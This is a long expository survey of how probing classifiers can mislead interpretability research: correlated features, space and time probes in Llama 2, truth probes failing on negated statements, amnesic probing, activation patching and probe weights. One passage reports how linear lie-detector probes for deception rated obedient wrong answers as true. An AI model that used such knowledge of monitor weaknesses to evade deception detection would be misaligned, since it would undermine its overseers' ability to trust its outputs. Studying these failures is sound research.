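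Their existing results give it little support. In the simulation, the networks trained with and without weight decay did about equally well on values of the variables outside the probe's training range, despite reverse scores of 0.99 and 0.78. On SVG-World, reverse R² fell by a third from the small DINOv3 to the large one, but the correlation in the other style barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. The trained ResNet-50 had the highest reverse R² in that comparison, 0.325, but a correlation of only 0.27.

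## Is the probe reading the named variable or something correlated with it?

A probe can beat probes trained on both the untrained network and the raw input without reading the variable it is named after. Training can give weight to any feature that helps predict the labels. In videos where heavier balls are always larger, a probe for mass can succeed by reading size.

A linear probe can use a correlated feature even when the right feature is sufficient by itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Such a probe gives weight to another feature whenever that feature helps separate the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin solution if a boundary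 can separate the classes and training runs long enough.

| Label | Entry 1 (the named variable) | Entry 2 (another feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 3 | −1 |
| No | −1 | −1 |
| No | −3 | 1 |

The sign of entry 1 gives the label in all four examples, while the sign of entry 2 gives it in only two. A boundary based on entry 1 alone has a margin of 1. A boundary based on the sum of the entries is √2 (about 1.41) from every example, which is the largest margin possible, so the probe learns the sum. It classifies all four examples correctly, but for a new activation (1, −2) the sum is −1, so it outputs "no" when entry 1 alone would give the correct label, "yes".

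### Place and date in Llama 2

Places have exact coordinates, but their names also correlate in text with many other things, such as languages, currencies and neighbouring towns. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time, though larger models had more.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) repeated the experiment with much larger models and far more names. They ran each name through Llama 2, saved the activation at its last token and fitted ridge regression probes to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The R² scores come from a layer 60% of the way through the network.

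| Names | Number | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Proximity error, random split | Proximity error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
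| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Scores rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. They were also higher for larger models.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could get such scores from a model with no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The probe could then compute

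predicted latitude = Σ (average latitude of country c) × (feature for country c)

and put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would come from the probe's labels, and the model would contain only a list of memberships.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. The last two columns of the table compare the proximity error, which is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to a name's true location than its own prediction does. With a country held out, the error more than doubled but stayed well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. For dates, it barely changed. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong coordinates. They took this as only weak evidence that the model itself had learned geographic features, because a hierarchy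 of regional features that cross borders could give the same result.

They drew the stronger overall conclusion that language models learn linear representations of space and time and have "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a compact model of the process behind the data. They did not claim to have found a full causal model. Researchers still reason this way. For example, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a nonlinear probe for coordinates at each layer and treats the probe's accuracy as evidence of how the model organises geographic knowledge.

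### The same probes on averaged word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran two of these analyses using static word vectors, such as GloVe and Word2Vec, instead of a language model. These vectors summarise which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, and each word's vector is the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and kept the same type of probe and train/test split. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

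The words whose vectors lie closest to the names of places in the east include British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those closest to the names of places in the west include "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words refers to longitude, but a probe can combine many such associations into a rough estimate of it.

Averaging gives two people or places with the same name the same vector, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It learns a vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table covers the names that have such a vector. Within-country and within-century correlations measure how well a probe orders items after subtracting each group's average. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude.

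| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
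| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2 on year of death. Their median error on places, however, is about twice Pythia's 1,192 km. Barenholtz also acknowledges that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already linked to the right person or place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

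On a world map, R² mostly measures whether a probe gets the country right. Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that is given each place's country and always answers with that country's average position. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for probes on Llama 2. The equivalent predictor for dates, which is given the century, has an R² that rounds to 1.00. Most of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors comes from getting the country or century right. Language models' own answers can also be much more accurate about countries than cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right country in 96.8% of cases and the right city in 23.0%.

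Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language models. He removed everything linearly predictable from the country from Llama 2's activations, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² was close to zero, as expected, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe therefore missed some of the layer's information about position within a country, probably because it was minimising total squared error, and mistakes about the country dominate that total. Removing the part that averaged static word vectors could also predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of this ordering within countries cannot be predicted linearly from those vectors.

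Barenholtz also held out larger blocks than Gurnee and Tegmark had. When he held out each of five continents in turn, R² was negative for everything he tested. It was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama 2, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. When he held out each of five periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia but negative for all the static vectors. In the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, the median error was 97 to 133 years for Llama 2 and 156 to 183 years for GloVe. So the language models generalised to missing periods somewhat better than word statistics did, though not to missing continents.

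### How word counts can produce a map

If averaged word vectors contain a rough map, the map must come from the counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive its shape. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear near each other. Models such as Word2Vec learn vectors that approximate the largest patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in a matrix M with entries

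Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

The entry Mᵢⱼ is positive when words i and j appear together more often than chance would predict. The main assumption is that, for words with positions in time or space, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two positions. Under this assumption, the entry for April and June equals the entry for August and October.

When the positions are evenly spaced around a circle, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so they appear along the leading directions of the word vectors. The first two waves together trace a circle, the shape that the months form in word vectors and in language models.

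A linear probe can rebuild the coordinate by adding up waves. For a position x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

When positions are evenly spread, the first wave alone gives an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. Three waves give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. A linear probe on a representation built only from word counts can therefore reach scores like those Gurnee and Tegmark reported.

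Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of language models, and found close agreement for months and historical years. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model that used only the distances between the states' centres gave leading patterns that broadly resembled those in both the word vectors and the activations. The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another. Many other words depend on the season ("ski" appears more often with "December", "beach" with "August"), and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to recover the circle.

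Barenholtz's missing continents need careful interpretation, because a linear probe can fail outside its training range even when the layer has an accurate map, if the map is curved. For example, suppose a layer stores the sine of an angle between −90° and 90°, which identifies the angle exactly. A linear probe trained only on angles between −45° and 45° does well in that range, but at 90° it predicts about 61°.

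### A rival explanation, or how place is learned

Gurnee and Tegmark framed their question as a choice between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world. Static word vectors plainly belong to the first category, so Barenholtz argues that a result they can reproduce cannot by itself be evidence for the second. He extends the argument to claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. He claims only that decoding accuracy and success on new names do not establish that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them.

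Karkada and colleagues' theory casts doubt on the choice between a probe reading location and a probe reading word co-occurrence. People write about nearby places together because the places are near each other, so co-occurrence counts reflect the geometry of the map. Similarly, a map drawn only from a table of distances between cities still represents the cities' relative positions. On this reading, a network learns a real representation of place from co-occurrence. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) offers some support, since a linear probe could recover coordinates from a language model trained on local descriptions, although a nonlinear probe was more accurate.

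Both readings predict that a probe for latitude will succeed, so its success can't decide between them. If decodable geometry is enough for a representation of place, then GloVe has one too, though a blurred one. Excluding GloVe requires a further criterion, such as finer detail, use by later layers or sensitivity to context. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location differs from what their names suggest. For example, a text might mention a restaurant called Little Tokyo in a suburb of Lima. Averaged word vectors for the name would point towards Japan, while a model that tracks where things are should point to Peru.

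### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes for truth failed more visibly because of correlates. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and tested them on topics absent from the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reimplemented the method on LLaMA 30B. Across three layers, their probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic they had not been trained on.

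Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that read truth should have handled negation, and one that had learned nothing would have scored about 50%. Scores below 50% suggest the probe was reading a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. One such feature could be whether the main words of a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in both versions.

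A probe reading a different property, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online", would also have scored well on the original data. Better data can rule out some of these properties. However, researchers can only train on statements with undisputed labels, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check.

A probe trained without labels can also detect something other than the named variable. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give confident outputs that add up to 1 for a statement and its negation. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, such a probe on the last layer gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It met both conditions by detecting the negation, and it distinguished true statements from false ones with 55% accuracy.

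Those supervised probes were nonlinear, but later studies found the same reversal with linear ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the language model, not the type of probe, causes it. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

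Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a probe reads truth or something correlated with it depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

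A balanced set of statements separates the two features involved. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact in four forms: plain and true, plain and false, negated and true, negated and false. If t₊ is the average activation for true plain statements minus the average for false ones, and t₋ is the same difference for negated statements, then

general truth direction ∝ t₊ + t₋

polarity-dependent direction ∝ t₊ − t₋

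The general direction tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, while the polarity-dependent direction tracks truth in plain statements and its opposite in negated ones (the exclusive-or of truth and negation). A probe can't tell the two apart using plain statements alone. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Even in those later layers, probes trained on simple facts transferred less well to statements that take several steps to check.

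### Testing for a correlate

The static word vectors are an example of a baseline built from the suspected correlate. There are two ways to compare such a baseline B with an activation h. One is to probe each separately and subtract the scores. The other, which *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes, is to give the probe both and measure what h adds:

gain = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

H_V is the same remaining uncertainty as in V-information. Suppose the target is one of four equally likely quarters of a map, the baseline gives only north or south, and the activation gives only east or west. Each supplies one bit about the target, so subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's gives 0. The conditional gain is one bit, because the activation adds the east-west information that the baseline lacks.

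In the same comparison with R², the gain from the activations depends heavily on the baseline. For latitude, GloVe vectors alone give an R² of 0.47, and Llama-2-7B's activations together with static vectors give 0.88, so the activations add 0.41. Using the true country as the baseline already gives 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 to add. For the force between two bodies, the natural baseline is the distance between them.

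Holding out a region of the variable tests whether the probe has learned a relationship that continues beyond its training examples. The region has to be larger than the units of the suspected correlate. Leaving out France tests for a feature specific to France but not for one that covers western Europe. A gap in the middle of the range is easier to interpret than a missing end, because a curved representation can make a linear probe fail at the ends. To test a probe for ball speed, a researcher could train it on slow and fast balls and test it on balls at speeds in between.

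The most direct test is to break the correlation in the data. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a time direction in presidential speeches and repeated the analysis within each party, so that a change of party could not be mistaken for a change of date. Breaking the correlation is even easier in a simulator, where a researcher can vary mass and size independently.

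von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went further and reversed the correlation. They tested earlier linear probes for truth and deception on Llama 3.3 70B, using three sets of examples in which true answers were unlikely, contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or disobeyed an instruction. In the third set, the model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer came in round ones. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4 on that set, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as the true one. The exception had an AUC of 0 on the set about a character's beliefs.

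They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts plus questions the model was told to answer wrongly, so that the true answer was both unlikely and against instructions. It scored 1.000 on all three sets. This was partly by design, but the probe also scored 0.976 on a separate test in which true and false answers followed the same instruction to play someone like a flat-earther. But on Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes had a nearly perfect AUC on all three sets and only 0.171 on the role-play test. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of correlates they have not yet identified.

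## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can read exactly the variable it is meant to read even if that variable has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer's activation has two entries, an object's colour and its speed, and the later layers use only the colour. A linear probe predicts speed with an R² of 1, but changing the speed entry does not change the output.

Belinkov points out that researchers train the network and the probe in separate steps, so the network's output plays no part in the probe's score. Training also does not force a layer to discard information the output doesn't need. In a transformer, information tends to persist, because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives instead of replacing it.

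### Variables the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. In a second set every subject was singular, and in a third every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. They then applied a small nonlinear probe to all the networks, using sentences that varied in tense and number.

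The scores hardly differed. On a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been constant in training and 82.9% when it had varied. For whether the subject was singular or plural, accuracy was 78.8% and 79.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

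Ravichander and colleagues used a simpler task to rule out any help from real language. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the "c" had nothing to do with the task. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information.

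These results show that the probe would score about the same whether or not a network trained on ordinary sentences uses tense. To find out whether the network does use it, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### Removing a variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a variable from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

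1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, this means h ← h − (w · h)w. The new activation has no component along w, so the probe gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
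5. Pass the changed activations to the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

Removing anything from an activation may lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues separately tested removing an equal number of random directions. If that lowers BERT's accuracy as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the variable. As a second control, they attached the correct labels to the changed activations and retrained the part of the network that follows. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the variable is enough to explain the drop.

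The table shows results for BERT's last layer, in percent. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its original accuracy was about 94%.

| Variable | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
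| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them caused the largest drop in performance. Across the six variables, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87).

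The evidence for that last finding is limited. With only six variables, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The sizes of the drops are also hard to compare, because removing dependency labels took out 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, while removing phrase ends took out 22. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the variables by importance. Phrase boundaries are a clear case, without relying on a correlation, of information that BERT's last layer contains but does not need for predicting words.

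Even this result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the phrase information also lowered accuracy more at some middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation.

Later layers can also rebuild a variable after it is removed from an earlier one. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers and probed the layers above it. Probe accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. The method removes only the information a linear probe can find, and later layers can use what remains.

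### When removal damages something else

Kumar and colleagues object that a probe is a poor guide to what should be removed, because it can also give weight to other features. Take the four activations from the earlier example, (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), where the label is the sign of the first entry but the maximum-margin probe learns the sum of the two. Now suppose the network's output depends only on the sign of the second entry, so the network makes no use of the named variable. Removing the probe's direction turns an activation (h₁, h₂) into

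((h₁ − h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2)

For a new activation (3, 1), the second entry changes from 1 to −1 and the output flips. Under amnesic probing, this would count as evidence that the network had used the variable. The removal is also incomplete, because both new entries still depend on h₁. The output now depends on h₁ too, which it did not before the removal.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained language classifiers. They made sure that a classifier did not use a variable, such as the presence of words like "never", by training it only on examples where the variable had one value. Then they applied nullspace projection to remove the variable. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing whenever the variable correlated with the correct answer in the data used for removal. On two tasks with Twitter posts, it fell below 60%. Removing random directions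 is not a good check for this error, because random directions seldom coincide with the features the task needs, while a probe trained on correlated data finds those features.

Newer methods remove fewer directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with two of these methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the variable. For dependency labels, each removed 41 directions, while nullspace projection removed 779, some of them redundant. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal, with the matching random control after the slash. Accuracy before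 removal was again 94%.

| Variable | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probe's directions for two of the three variables, so those two results gave no evidence that BERT uses the variables. The newer methods did more damage than their controls every time. BERT's predictions therefore depend on these variables, or on something correlated with them, but much less than the original drops to 7% and 12% suggested.

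Correlation is a problem for the newer methods too. In the example with four activations, the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection removes the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. If the second entry also correlated with the label, its average would differ between the classes, and mean projection would remove part of it as well.

Other researchers have removed smaller pieces. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that, in four image classifiers, the units that probes single out are only weakly related to the units whose removal harms performance. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features and compared those that mattered to a truth probe with those that mattered to the model. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same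 number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. A probe can evidently rely on features the model hardly uses as well as features it does use.

### Patching one run into another

Activation patching replaces part of an activation instead of removing a variable from it:

1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a target input, up to a chosen layer.
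3. Replace the activation of one token at that layer with the saved activation from the source.
4. Let the later layers compute the output from this mixture.

If the output moves towards the answer for the source input, the replaced activation affects the answer. This test doesn't require training a probe or deciding in advance how the layer stores the variable.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both patching and linear probes to a 12-layer vision transformer. They had trained it to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error. In the main experiment, one image contained two objects, and the other was the same image with one object removed. The probes predicted the total count from a single token, either one that covered an object or the global token.

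| Token and layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Low | Changes the answer if the patch adds or removes an object |
| Object, middle | Weak but rising | Changes the answer even if both images have that object in that place |
| Object, final | Above 90% | None |
| Global, middle | Above 90% | None |
| Global, final | High | Changes the answer |

Information can be decodable without affecting the network's answer. For example, a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the global token and doesn't use the object tokens after the last layer. The object tokens in the final layers can therefore contain a perfect count without influencing the answer.

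In the middle layers, by contrast, a token affected the network's count even though a probe could not reliably read the count from it. Huang and Chang took the token of an object that was present in both images and copied it from the two-object image into the one-object image. The network's answer went from one to two, although the number of objects in the image had not changed. The token must have contained something about the rest of the image it came from. With larger counts, the effect was only partial. When they copied one object's token from a four-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose only to two.

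The probe's low accuracy is consistent with the patch's strong effect. The probe had to distinguish ten counts in images with random layouts, whereas the patch only had to carry a difference between two particular images. The probe also had only 750 training images for activations with 768 entries, so its low accuracy may be partly due to a lack of data. The patching results come from 20 pairs of images and a single network, but they are enough to show that a layer can matter for a variable that a linear probe reads poorly.

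The global token in the middle layers needs a different explanation. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing information from the object tokens into it. If so, those layers overwrite the patched count with the target's own count. A failed patch therefore shows that the network's answer did not depend on that copy at that point, but the network may still use the copy when nothing overwrites it.

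### Object positions in a language model

Interventions can also support a probe's reading. Belinkov describes an early case in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. The Othello edits are another case.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, has a spatial world model, which they define as a structured representation of objects' locations in three-dimensional space. They used sentences that described two objects in one of six relations, such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three reported layers.

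They then reduced the probe's directions to three dimensions and used these to build a vector v for each relation. Just before the model answered, they added the vector to the activation of the last token:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The model had to say where the object was, and the edit counted as a success if the answer contained the intended relation. Out of 100 trials each, "above", "below" and "left" succeeded every time, "right" 79 times, "in front" 62 times and "behind" 5 times. The overall rate was 74.3%.

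Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation when it generates text. The edits changed the answers, but the experiment does not separate an object's position from the word for that position. Every sentence contains the word for the spatial relation, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word. Adding a vector immediately before the answer could make the word "above" more likely without changing the model's representation of the cup's position. Tehenan and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors of the same size.

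The Othello edits were a stricter test because changing one disc had to change which other squares the network predicted as legal moves. A comparable test for language would be to edit the network's representation of the cup's location early in the text, then ask the network about a book whose location the text gives relative to the cup.

The probes read all the relations almost perfectly, but steering success ranged from 5% to 100%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several words. But steering worked far less well for "behind", which is a single word, so their explanation works only if a poor estimate of the front–back axis affected both relations.

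### States the network never produces

An intervention can change the output in exactly the expected way and still give a false picture of how the network works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden units. In a version with convenient numbers, the input is x, the units are

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Nothing reads the first unit, the second is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

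Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The sum of the first two units has to change from 1 to 3, so the patch adds 1 to each and the activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3, because the patch switched on the second unit, which is never active for any real input. The researcher could mistake this result for evidence that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0) and uses it from there.

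Replacing the first two units completely gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The partial patch had an effect and the full replacement had none, which is a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to the same pattern in a language-model experiment from the 2023 paper. Patching along one direction reduced the gap between the scores of two candidate answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole component containing that direction did not reduce it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

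Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily create unnatural activations. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at √2 times its radius. They also tested three common intervention methods on language models, including adding the difference between two average activations, and all three produced activations outside the usual range.

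An edit that produces unnatural activations does no harm if the later layers cancel the unnatural part, for example because their weights multiply it by zero. But in a small circuit that Grant and colleagues built, adding the difference between two classes' average activations moved one input into the other class through a unit that was inactive for every natural input. The same edit could look harmless in one context and cause a wrong answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

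An intervention can also have little effect even when the network uses the variable. The network may rely on another copy of it, or later layers may restore the original value, as in the Othello model. The edit may also follow the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that edits along an unregularised probe's direction barely changed a model's output, even where edits along a ridge probe's direction did change it.

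*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared six sizes of the language model Pythia at eight points in training. Linear probes read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest point tested. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no more effect than adding a random one. In four of the others, it made the answers worse. A direction that predicts a variable almost perfectly may therefore be useless for changing what the model does. Pythia may still have used the variables, since each edit changed only one layer along one direction.

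## Does the probe's direction show where the variable is stored?

A probe's weights are trained to predict the variable, so they don't necessarily point in the direction the activations move when the variable changes. Editing the activations along the probe's weights can therefore move them in the wrong direction.

Take a layer with two units,

h₁ = z + n

h₂ = n

where z is the target variable and n is something unrelated, such as the brightness of the scene. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives z exactly, so a probe with the weights (1, −1) has an R² of 1. The two weights are equally large, yet h₂ contains nothing about z. The probe uses it only to cancel n. If h₂ were n/10, the weights would be (1, −10), and the unit with no information about z would have by far the larger one.

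Raising z by 1 while n stays the same moves the activation by (1, 0), so only adding a multiple of (1, 0) changes z alone. The probe's weights, (1, −1), point 45 degrees away from that direction. Adding them to the activation has the same effect as raising z by 2 and lowering n by 1, so it changes the brightness too.

### From weights to a pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain scans, where researchers often took large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. They call the weights a filter, and the direction in which the measurements change with the extracted signal a pattern. For a probe with output ŝ = w · h, the pattern is

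a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, let z have a variance of 1 and n a variance of 4. Then h₁ has a variance of 5, h₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4, so

Σw = (5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0)

The probe's output is z, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), the direction in which z moves the activations.

The correction amounts to regressing each unit on the probe's output, the same direction of prediction as in reverse predictivity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses "encoding probe" for a model that predicts activations from a variable, and "decoding probe" for the usual kind. Haufe and colleagues show that, for least squares without a penalty, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each unit and the target, so a researcher can calculate it without fitting a probe. With yes-or-no labels,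 this covariance is proportional to the difference between the unit's average activations in the two classes.

The correction was tested on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a weak signal and a strong distractor. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A penalty on the squared weights raised this to 0.76, while patterns calculated from the probes had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The probes also gave large weights to an area that contained the distractor but no signal, and did so consistently across repetitions. A unit unrelated to the variable can therefore have a stable and statistically significant weight.

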